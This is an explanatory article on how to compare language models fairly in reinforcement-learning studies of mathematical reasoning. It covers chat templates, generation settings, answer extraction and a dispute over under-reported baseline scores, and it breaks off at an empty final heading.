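# Fair comparison of language models across families in reinforcement-learning studies

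## What a reinforcement-learning study compares, and when the comparison is fair

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers can train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics is the usual subject because a short program can check an answer against a key. A typical study tests an existing model on a fixed set of questions, trains it in this way, and then tests it on the same questions again. The reported gain is the later score minus the earlier one.

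Both scores depend on how the researchers phrase the questions, how long they let the model write, and how their software finds the answer in the text. If these choices affect one model more than the other, subtracting one score from the other gives the wrong result.

### The models and the training

Pretraining on text produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a mathematics problem, it may solve the problem and then start writing a new one. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it on requests paired with good replies. They usually format these pairs with a chat template, which surrounds a question with special tokens and default instructions before the model sees it. A distilled model has learned from text that a stronger model wrote. A reinforcement-learning run can begin from any of these models, and the one it begins from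 is called the "starting model".

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their pretraining data and recipe. The families that appear most often in this literature are Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. Models within a family differ in size and in later training. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B has about seven billion parameters and extra pretraining on mathematics.

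*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Earlier work on language models often scored outputs with a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not.

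The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the model under training, to estimate what score to expect. Instead, GRPO uses the average score of several responses to the same question. The original version sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. RLVR studies kept the averaging but replaced the reward model with the checking program.

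DeepSeek's own run for the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows what one training step involves:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 responses in all.
2. A program checks each response and assigns a reward *r* for a correct answer, plus a reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags.
3. Within each group of 16, every response gets an "advantage": its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
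4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the change small.

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and we ignore the reward for tags, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the general principle that under GRPO a response has value only relative to the other responses to the same prompt.

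DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 reinforcement-learning steps. DeepSeek required mathematical answers in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a program could check them reliably. A checker that reads only the box gives no reward for a correct answer outside it. Training therefore pushes the model to use the required format as well as to answer correctly.

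### From a question to a score

Evaluation follows similar steps. Software wraps the question in a prompt, with or without a chat template. The model generates a response under fixed settings, such as a maximum length and a temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. An answer extractor finds the final answer, and a comparison routine checks it against the key. This routine can wrongly reject correct answers, such as 0.5 when the key is 1/2, because the strings differ. Finally, the software averages the results over questions, and often over repeated attempts at each.

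*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example of an unfair comparison. A school science test question asks for a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with RLVR ended with the letter B inside \boxed{}, the typesetting command that frames a result. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

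Every step of an evaluation can change the score, so subtracting one score from another is not a fair comparison when the two were produced by different procedures. *R$^3$L* (2026), for example, reports scores with answers in tags and cautions against comparing them with the boxed-answer scores in many developers' technical reports. Before any of the study's training, the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower with tags than with boxes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored nearly the same either way. An unfamiliar answer format can therefore lower scores more for some model families than for others.

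The final average also comes in more than one form. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it: generate n responses to a question, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

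pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible k-response selections that contain no correct response. If 2 of 10 responses are correct, pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten responses and 56 ways to choose five of the eight wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased low. The benchmark's pass@k is the mean of the per-question pass@k values.

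Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently. A model that solves each question half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of about 97%. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k, including k = 1.

Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Effect of one question on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
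| MATH-500 | Competition problems from the larger MATH collection | 500 | 0.2 points |
| AMC | American Mathematics Competitions | 40 or 83, depending on the version | 2.5 or 1.2 points |
| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder competition | 30 per year | 3.3 points |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | About 14,000 | Under 0.01 points |

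MMLU lies mostly outside mathematics. Researchers use it to ask whether what a model learned from mathematical training carries over to other subjects.

### When measurement errors cancel

Think of each measured score as a real score plus an error. The real score is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the prompt suits it and a careful reader marks whatever answer it states. (What "suits it" means is partly a judgment, which is one reason to state the protocol in full.) The error is negative when the measurement understates the model. Subtracting one measured score from the other gives:

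**reported gain = real gain + (error on the trained model − error on the starting model)**

The invented numbers below show what this means for a model whose real score rises from 50% to 55%.

| What the measurement misses | Starting model | Trained model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| 10 points on both models | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 10 points on the starting model only | 40 | 55 | 15 |
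| 10 points on the trained model only | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| One fifth of each model's correct answers | 40 | 44 | 4 |

An error that shifts both models' scores by the same number of points cancels out of the gain, however large it is. In the table, an error on the starting model alone triples the measured gain. The bottom row shows that using the same extractor for both models does not guarantee exact cancellation, because losing the same *proportion* of correct answers lowers the better model's score by more points.

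The error is likely to fall on the starting model. RLVR trains a model under a particular prompt and rewards answers that a particular program can read, so a later test under similar conditions suits the trained model more than the starting model, which has had no such practice. On 500 questions like the one about the runner, Lyu measured a gain of 30.6 points with a box-only extractor but only 9.8 with an extractor that reads both forms. Lyu calls the difference format gain. The prompt can cause a similar error. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point out that a base model that saw no chat templates in pretraining faces an unfamiliar input when researchers apply one, so its first score is probably too low.

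In their 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement-learning papers against official or standardized scores for the same starting models. Most of the seven had substantially under-reported the starting score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below its starting model, properly measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu acknowledge that the check is not perfectly even-handed, because some of the official scores come from prompts that include a few solved examples, while a paper may have used none. Still, adding examples to a prompt requires no training, and a method that improves reasoning ought to raise scores by more than that.

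Published scores for trained models can also be too high or too low. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-scored published models under one protocol, averaging 32 attempts per question. Open-RS3-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, while the score of Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B on AMC 2023 rose from 79.3% to 85.7%. Some of these gaps reflect different metrics and sampling settings, so they show how sensitive the scores are to those choices and do not establish that anyone made a mistake.

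Part of the error is chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1. Scores varied most on AIME and AMC. They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks like these. Averaging over runs reduces chance error, but not the error from an extractor that misses the same answers every time.

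Fair comparison was already a problem in reinforcement learning before researchers applied it to language models. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that random seeds and implementation details could change the apparent ranking of algorithms on simulated control tasks. Agarwal and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers who can do only a few runs should report intervals instead of single scores.

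### Three claims, three comparisons

Even an accurately measured gain supports only some of the conclusions that papers draw from it. A paper may claim that the model now scores higher, that the method works in general, or that the method teaches new reasoning, and each claim needs a different comparison.

To show that a model now scores higher, researchers need the starting model and the trained model on the same questions, with equal care over prompts and extraction and with the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring practice of reporting pass@k for the trained model while giving the base model far fewer attempts, which credits training with the benefit of extra search. DeepSeek-R1-Zero offers a simple illustration. Its 77.9% is an average over single responses, and it reached 86.7% when the evaluation pooled several responses and took the most common answer. Setting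 86.7% against the starting model's 15.6% would count the vote as part of the training. (DeepSeek's stated gain correctly uses the single-response score at both ends.)

Improving on the starting model also means less if ordinary instruction tuning improves on it more. In standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and a reinforcement-learning version, SimpleRL-Zoo, scored 76.9%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. SimpleRL-Zoo's gain over the base model is well outside the noise, but it does not show that the method is the best use of that model.

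Results from one model cannot show that a training method works in general. Researchers have to repeat the training on several families and compare each trained model with its own starting model. If the claim concerns one ingredient, such as a new reward, they also need a control run that differs only in that ingredient. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with correct rewards. Both models improved, but Qwen improved much more. On MATH-500, Qwen rose from 40.8% to 71.0% and Llama from 32.5% to 38.6%. On a set of synthetic logic puzzles, Qwen rose from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama from 0.8% to 21.0%. Several more surprising results, including gains from rewards that carry no correct information about the answer, appeared mainly where the model was already good at the task. However, the Qwen model was a base model and the Llama model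 was instruction-tuned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of family.

The claim that training adds new reasoning ability is the hardest to test, because a model can score higher just by solving more reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), therefore compare the trained and starting models at large k, where k is the number of attempts allowed per problem. If training has added reasoning ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the starting model.

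With many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer. In *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a base model reached a pass@k of 100% on a set of probability problems after 8,192 attempts, but the test set contained only 30 distinct answers. Random guessing among 30 answers would find the right one within 100 tries about 97% of the time. Generation settings and model size also affect pass@k comparisons. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that a higher temperature raised pass@k at large k, and that a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every k tested.

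Another kind of comparison tests which of the trained model's choices produce the gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) let the base model write the response but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the improvement seems to come from a small number of decisions. Finding out whether the base model could have made those decisions unaided, given enough attempts, still requires a comparison at large k.

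## Prompt format and generation settings

A comparison between a trained model and its starting model can mislead if the prompt suits the trained model better, even when both get the same questions and the same number of attempts. This happens most easily when a study starts from a base model and puts every question in a chat template. The template can lower the base model's score by 20 points or more, and reinforcement learning can recover those points without making the model any better at mathematics.

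### How a chat template lowers a starting score

A chat template uses special tokens to mark where the system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. The default system message is often a line such as "You are a helpful assistant." An instruction-tuned model has trained on many conversations in this layout, so it writes an answer after the token that opens the assistant's turn. A base model may answer in an odd format, continue past the answer, or not answer at all if its training text contained few conversations in this layout.

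Suppose researchers now train this base model with GRPO under the same template. Some of the sampled responses will solve the problem and box the result, and each update makes such responses more likely. After enough steps, the model reliably answers questions in the template. Its score has risen, but the researchers could have achieved part of that gain without training by removing the template. The template made the base model's score much too low but barely affected the trained model's, so the error does not cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

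Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how large this error can be in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave two Qwen2.5-Math base models the same questions in four formats: alone, after four solved examples, in Qwen's mathematics template, and in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template. Qwen's template adds a request to reason step by step and box the answer. The R1 template describes an assistant who thinks inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 and the average percentage across five mathematics benchmarks.

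| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Four solved examples first | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning, using the bare question in some runs and one of the two templates in others. Given a suitable set of training questions, all three prompts led to an average of about 40%. Compared with the starting averages in the table, the gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with no template. The size of the gain therefore depended mostly on how far the prompt had lowered the starting average. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroys an ability which training then rebuilds, and that researchers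 should be more conservative in crediting large gains to reinforcement learning.

Results with different training questions also support this. Under the Qwen template, the best final result came from training on GSM8K, which nearly doubled the test score even though its grade-school problems are far easier than the test questions. Such problems can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so the training probably brought out what it could already do. Under the R1 template, which fits the model worse, training had to do more than restore the model's habit of answering, and runs on narrow question sets levelled off at lower scores.

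Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, separated the effect of the template from that of random sampling. They tested models with and without the official template. In each case they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and also the average of 16 responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The limit was 4,096 tokens throughout. These are some of their MATH-500 scores:

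| Model | Greedy, no template | Sampled, no template | Greedy, template | Sampled, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.6 | 3.1 | none exists | none exists |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 38.2 |

Switching between greedy decoding and sampling changed these scores by at most 4 points. Using the template lowered scores by 20 to 28 points for the two Qwen base models and by about 1 point for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on it.

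Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them random or wrong, and compared the training curves with the model's greedy score before training and without a template, which was 72.2%. They found that the apparent gains largely reflected adaptation to the template and converged to that score. They interpret the result as recall of memorized questions, because Qwen2.5 models can complete many MATH-500 questions from a fragment, as Tu and colleagues also found. The match between the scores shows that a starting score of about 50% was the wrong reference point, but it does not by itself establish memorization, since two models can both score 72% while solving different questions.

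*BV-Blend* (2026), a study of a new training algorithm, still uses the default chat template to train and evaluate its main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using one template throughout is consistent, but it does not remove the initial mismatch between the model and the template. Also reporting the starting model's score without a template would show how much of a gain could come from adapting to the template.

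### No prompt is neutral across families

Model families other than Qwen2.5 need a template, so dropping it for every model would not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered when given only the question. Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, answered least often.

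Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-Math on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the model behave much like an instruction-tuned one before any further training. This would also explain why the model does well with a bare question, which matches that format, and badly with a template that surrounds the question with other text. This is a hypothesis, although Alibaba does report using question–answer pairs in the model's pretraining.

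A study that gives all families the same prompt therefore does not treat them equally. With bare questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 67.6% on MATH-500 and the Llama-3.1-8B base model scores 1.6%. Much of that 66-point gap may come from Llama failing to answer in a usable form, so it does not measure the difference in mathematical ability. The R1 template instead handicaps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scores zero with it. Training either model with a prompt that suits it badly leaves more room for a spurious gain.

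The effect of prompt format depends on instruction tuning as well as model family. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared a mathematics prompt inside the model's own template, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with the full prompt and consistently worse with the bare question. Wu and colleagues tested models on Minerva Math, a set of 272 quantitative problems. Under greedy decoding, the official template raised the scores of three instruction-tuned models, two from Qwen and one from Llama, by 5.5 points each, but lowered the scores of the two Qwen base models by 5.5 and 4.8 points. Changing the template alone could therefore shift a comparison between a base model and an instruction-tuned one by about 11 points on this benchmark.

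The gap between boxed and tagged answers varies in the same way, even among instruction-tuned models. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in both formats before training. The table shows the percentage correct on GSM8K and the change on two other benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K, box | GSM8K, tags | Change on GSM8K | Change on MATH-500 | Change on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
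| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 73.8 | 66.5 | −7.3 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.3 | 85.3 | −7.0 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 72.3 | 73.6 | +1.3 | +1.4 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2 | 93.8 | +0.6 | +4.2 | +7.3 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the Qwen2.5 loss to extensive practice with boxes during instruction tuning, and the Qwen3 gain to training on tagged reasoning. The Qwen2.5 loss also varies by benchmark, at about 7 points on GSM8K and under 2 on MATH-500. No single correction for tags would therefore work across the Qwen family, or even for one model across benchmarks.

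### A prompt made of filler text

A prompt can raise a score without containing anything useful for the task. In June 2025 the Spurious Rewards team, which had trained models on random and incorrect rewards, published a prompt made of the placeholder text that the LaTeX command \lipsum generates. Putting MATH-500 questions into this text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, with no training. The placeholder text also outperformed the prompts of two other research projects. In the team's earlier tests, adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised the 7B model's score by 15.0 points and the 1.5B model's by 24.2.

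For comparison, the team had reported that training with random rewards raised the 7B model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. The filler text, which cannot have taught the model any mathematics, raised it by nearly as much. The model must already have been able to solve those extra problems, and the default prompt must have kept it from doing so. A rise of about 20 points from this model's default-prompt score is therefore weak evidence of new reasoning, although this does not prove that random-reward training works in the same way as the filler.

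One response is to search for the best prompt before measuring the starting model. The search needs questions that are not in the test set, because a prompt picked as the best of many on the test set will score higher there partly by luck. The trained model needs the same search, since otherwise the comparison would favour the starting model.

### Temperature, top-p and response length

After fixing the prompt, researchers must also choose generation settings, including temperature and top-p. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a top-p of 0.9 discards roughly the least likely tenth of the probability. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied each setting for nine models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. These figures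 are averaged over random seeds, so they do not simply reflect chance variation between runs. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores, while higher top-p values generally improved performance without making scores less stable.

Generation settings vary widely across published evaluations. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the AIME settings of 21 open reasoning models and found temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and from 1 to 64 responses per question. A difference between scores from two papers may therefore reflect the settings as much as the models.

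One recommendation is to tune temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keep those values for every benchmark. Using identical settings for the starting and trained models is simpler but can favour one of them. For example, if a starting model does best at temperature 0.6 and its trained version at 1.0, testing both at 1.0 overstates the gain from training because the starting model scores below its best. Separate tuning avoids this, provided that both models get the same number of tuning trials and that the tuning questions are not the test questions.

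A limit on response length can turn a correct solution into a wrong answer, because the extractor finds no answer if the model reaches the limit before stating one. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit for three models and found that lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. Suppose, hypothetically, that a starting model and a trained model would each solve 60% of the questions with unlimited space, but the limit cuts off one fifth of the starting model's correct solutions and none of the trained model's. The scores would be 48% and 60%, a gain of 12 points, although both models can solve the same share of the questions.

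Training can easily produce such a difference, because a run that gives no reward to responses that overshoot the limit also teaches the model to finish in time. A higher limit does not help a model that repeats itself until it runs out of space. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that on MATH-500 the rate of repetition in responses could be as high as about 40% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 20% for the 7B version, but only about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These figures suggest that the Qwen models had more to gain from learning to stop, which is a real improvement for users but not an improvement in mathematics.

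The computer used for evaluation also affects scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical evaluations on five computing clusters, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one 1.5B model and 6 for a 7B model. Running both checkpoints on the same machines with the same software removes this source of error.

### Instruction position and dataset version

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) examined evaluation choices that papers seldom report. The study tested four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and averaged scores over 64 responses per question. Repeating an evaluation with no changes moved the scores by at most 1.4 points, which is a rough baseline for judging the effects of other choices.

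Placing the instruction to reason step by step before the question instead of after it changed AIME scores by less than 2 points. The version of the AIME dataset had a larger effect, up to 3.9 points. Some public copies describe every figure in drawing code, while others leave figures out, and models usually scored higher with the full description. Two papers that report AIME 2024 scores may therefore have given their models different information.

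The largest effect was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct one usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Models did best when the correct answer always came first, which is the default in some evaluation software. Zhu and colleagues put the correct answer first in their standard runs, and their scores were 2.2 to 6.5 points above DeepSeek's official figures for the same four models. A team that trained one of these models, tested it using software with that default and compared the result with the official score could report a gain of several points even if the training had no effect.

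These effects are much smaller than the drop of 20 points or more that a template can cause in a Qwen base model's score. They matter because the claimed improvements are often small too, especially for distilled models that already score well. Zhu and colleagues advise researchers to rerun the starting model under the same conditions as the trained one rather than copy its score from the developer's report.

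### The dispute over seven papers

In an essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined under-reported starting scores in seven reinforcement-learning papers, including the Spurious Rewards paper, the paper on training with one example, and three papers that reward a model for its own confidence. Where a paper's starting score was much lower than the official or standardized one, they looked for a likely cause in the prompt, the answer parsing, the temperature or the token limit. They argue that better settings could have produced much of the improvement without changing the model's weights.

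The gains reported in the Spurious Rewards paper depend heavily on the starting model's measured score. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training and gained 28.8 points with correct rewards, 21.4 with random rewards and 16.4 with a reward for format alone. The trained models scored about 78%, 70% and 65%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the starting model scored 64.3%, which would reduce the gains to about 14, 6 and 1 points.

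In the discussion under the essay, a reader objected to this kind of subtraction because the higher starting score came from a different evaluation, which nobody had run on the trained models. A better evaluation might add 15 points to every model, leaving the original gains unchanged, or it might raise only the untrained model's score. The essay's numbers were consistent with both possibilities. The reader also found 49% believable because Alibaba's own report gave the base model 55.4% with four solved examples in the prompt.

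The authors replied that 55.4% referred to the full MATH collection and not to MATH-500, on which other papers had also found about 64% for this model. They agreed that re-testing every model under one reliable setup would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the trained weights from the papers had not been released. They restated their claim more narrowly, saying that if a change of generation settings can raise accuracy, a rise in accuracy does not show that training improved reasoning. The exchange supports the reader's final view that the seven papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions, which is a weaker claim than saying the conclusions were false.

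The one-example paper also compared training with prompting. Including its single training example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, and its average over six benchmarks from 22.4% to 37.4%. Prompting thus produced most of the apparent gain, but training on the example still scored higher than every prompt with examples that the paper tried. The choice of example also seems to matter, since the four standard examples in Liu and colleagues' test raised the same model's score to only 61.6%.

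Testing the starting and trained models under the same protocol comes closer to answering the reader. Hochlehnert and colleagues had already done this for three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other projects had trained with reinforcement learning, and the trained models still scored 12 to 15 points higher than the starting model on MATH-500. Shi and colleagues later tested the reader's idea of a uniform shift more directly, although not on the seven papers' models. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on DAPO, a collection of mathematics problems, with answers in tags, and then scored them with both tags and boxes. The table shows how many points each model gained on GSM8K when scored with boxes instead of tags. Critique-GRPO is a variant of GRPO that learns from written criticism of failed attempts, and R3L is Shi and colleagues' own method.

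| Model tested | 1.5B: change from tags to boxes | 7B: change from tags to boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | +7.3 | +7.0 |
| After GRPO | +10.2 | +6.9 |
| After Critique-GRPO | −0.5 | +19.4 |
| After R3L | +6.7 | +4.6 |

For the 7B model trained with GRPO, the better format added 7 points both before and after training, so the gain from training barely changed. With Critique-GRPO, boxes made no real difference to the trained 1.5B model but added 19 points to the trained 7B model. These shifts could not have been predicted from the starting model alone. When Shi and colleagues instead trained the 1.5B model on GSM8K itself, GRPO's gain was 14.9 points with tags and 6.0 with boxes, which is consistent with more than half of the 14.9 points coming from learning to use the tags.

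Scoring a model in one format before training and the other after can change the sign of the result. After training on DAPO with R3L, the 1.5B model improved by 5.6 points when the starting and trained scores both used tags, and by 5.0 when both used boxes. Subtracting the boxed starting score from the tagged trained score gives −1.7, while subtracting the tagged starting score from the boxed trained score gives +12.3.

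### One model with two starting scores

The same problem arises between two studies of Qwen2.5-7B. In *Mirage or Method?*, this base model started at 40.8% on MATH-500 and reached 71.0% after training with correct rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.6%. Suppose also that another training run, tested as in *Mirage or Method?*, ended at 57.5%. The apparent gains are:

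| Trained score | Measured from 40.8 | Measured from 64.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 71.0 | +30.2 | +6.4 |
| 57.5 | +16.7 | −7.1 |

With the higher starting score, most of the first gain disappears and the second becomes a loss. But the right-hand column does not measure the effect of training, because each entry is the difference between scores from two different protocols. The gain under Hochlehnert and colleagues' protocol would be the trained model's score under that same protocol minus 64.6, and that trained score is unknown.

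Changing the protocol raised the starting model's score by 23.8 points. If the first trained model's score did not change, the gain from training would be 6.4 points. If it rose by 10 points, the gain would be 16.4. A rise of the full 23.8 would restore the original gain of 30.2, but it would also put the trained model at 94.8%, well above the 83.9% of the best reinforcement-learning version of Qwen2.5-7B that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested. The model at 57.5% would show a loss if its score did not change, but a gain if it rose by more than 7.1 points. A rise of the full 23.8 would bring it to an ordinary 81.3%.

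Wu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 40.0% with its chat template and 67.6% without, close to the two starting scores here, so a template mismatch is a plausible cause of the gap. Their instruction-tuned Qwen model scored almost the same either way. If the same holds for a model trained under the template, the true gain for the first model would be nearer to 6 points than to 30. This is a guess, because nobody has re-tested that model. Running the starting and trained checkpoints under both protocols would measure the gain directly. This would take four evaluations and no further training.

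## Answer extraction

If training changes where a model writes its answers, the extractor may find more of them, and the score can rise even if the answers are no better. Lyu measured this effect by scoring the same saved responses with two extractors. For four pairs of starting and trained models with about seven billion parameters each, 82% of the measured gain on non-mathematical multiple-choice questions disappeared under the second extractor. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain disappeared.

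### How extractors find an answer

Most extractors are short programs that search for fixed patterns of text, and each kind can miss correct answers.

| Method | What it uses | A correct answer it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Last box | The contents of the last \boxed{} | "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." |
| Answer line | Whatever follows "Answer:" | The letter B in a box |
| Letter in the text | An option letter, for example after "answer is" | An option written out without its letter |
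| Last number | The last number in the response | "She has 12 apples left after 3 days." |
| Symbolic comparison | Whether an extracted expression equals the key mathematically | An equal expression in notation the program cannot parse |
| Language model as reader | The whole response | An answer that the reader misunderstands |

Extractors also differ in how they treat repeated or missing answers. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used only the first box after the model's hidden reasoning. If that box was missing or unreadable, the response was marked wrong, even if the correct value appeared in plain text. The extractor of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public reinforcement-learning project, returns the entire response when it finds no box. Lyu's tests compared the first character of the extracted text with the answer key, so a response without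 a box that began with the word "Answer" counted as choosing option A. Accidental matches like this gave credit to about 7% of the starting models' multiple-choice responses and 5% of the trained models'.

Looser patterns find more answers, but they can also pick up text that is not the model's answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) warns of this risk, although a manual check of its own data found no such errors. Lyu did find them in a pilot study, where a permissive extractor extracted an answer from 10% of the starting model's responses and 4% of the trained model's that in fact stated none.

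For mathematics, the program must also recognize different ways of writing the same value. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit of common mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Such checkers seldom accept wrong answers, whereas language models that judge correctness tend to accept too many of them. In one study the review cites, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

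A language model can be used only to find the answer, while a program compares it with the key. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) used text patterns first and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only when those failed. Multiple-choice tests can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities that the tested model assigns to the options. The widely used lm-evaluation-harness does this by default for MMLU, so a model cannot gain there just by writing its answers in a format that is easier to extract.

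Extraction matters little when every model follows the requested format. *ABCD* (2026) found that most models followed it in about 98% of their responses on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. When extraction fails, the cause is often simple. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) traced most failures on MATH to answers that were not boxed, not to errors in parsing mathematics.

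Models from different families can differ in how often they box their final answers. On Korean questions, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found a boxed answer in 99.9% of responses from Qwen3-14B but only 87.4% from OLMo-3-1125-32B. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) used one extraction program for all models because scores are highly sensitive to extraction. This makes the rules consistent, but the program may still find a larger proportion of one model's answers than another's.

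### Scoring the same responses twice

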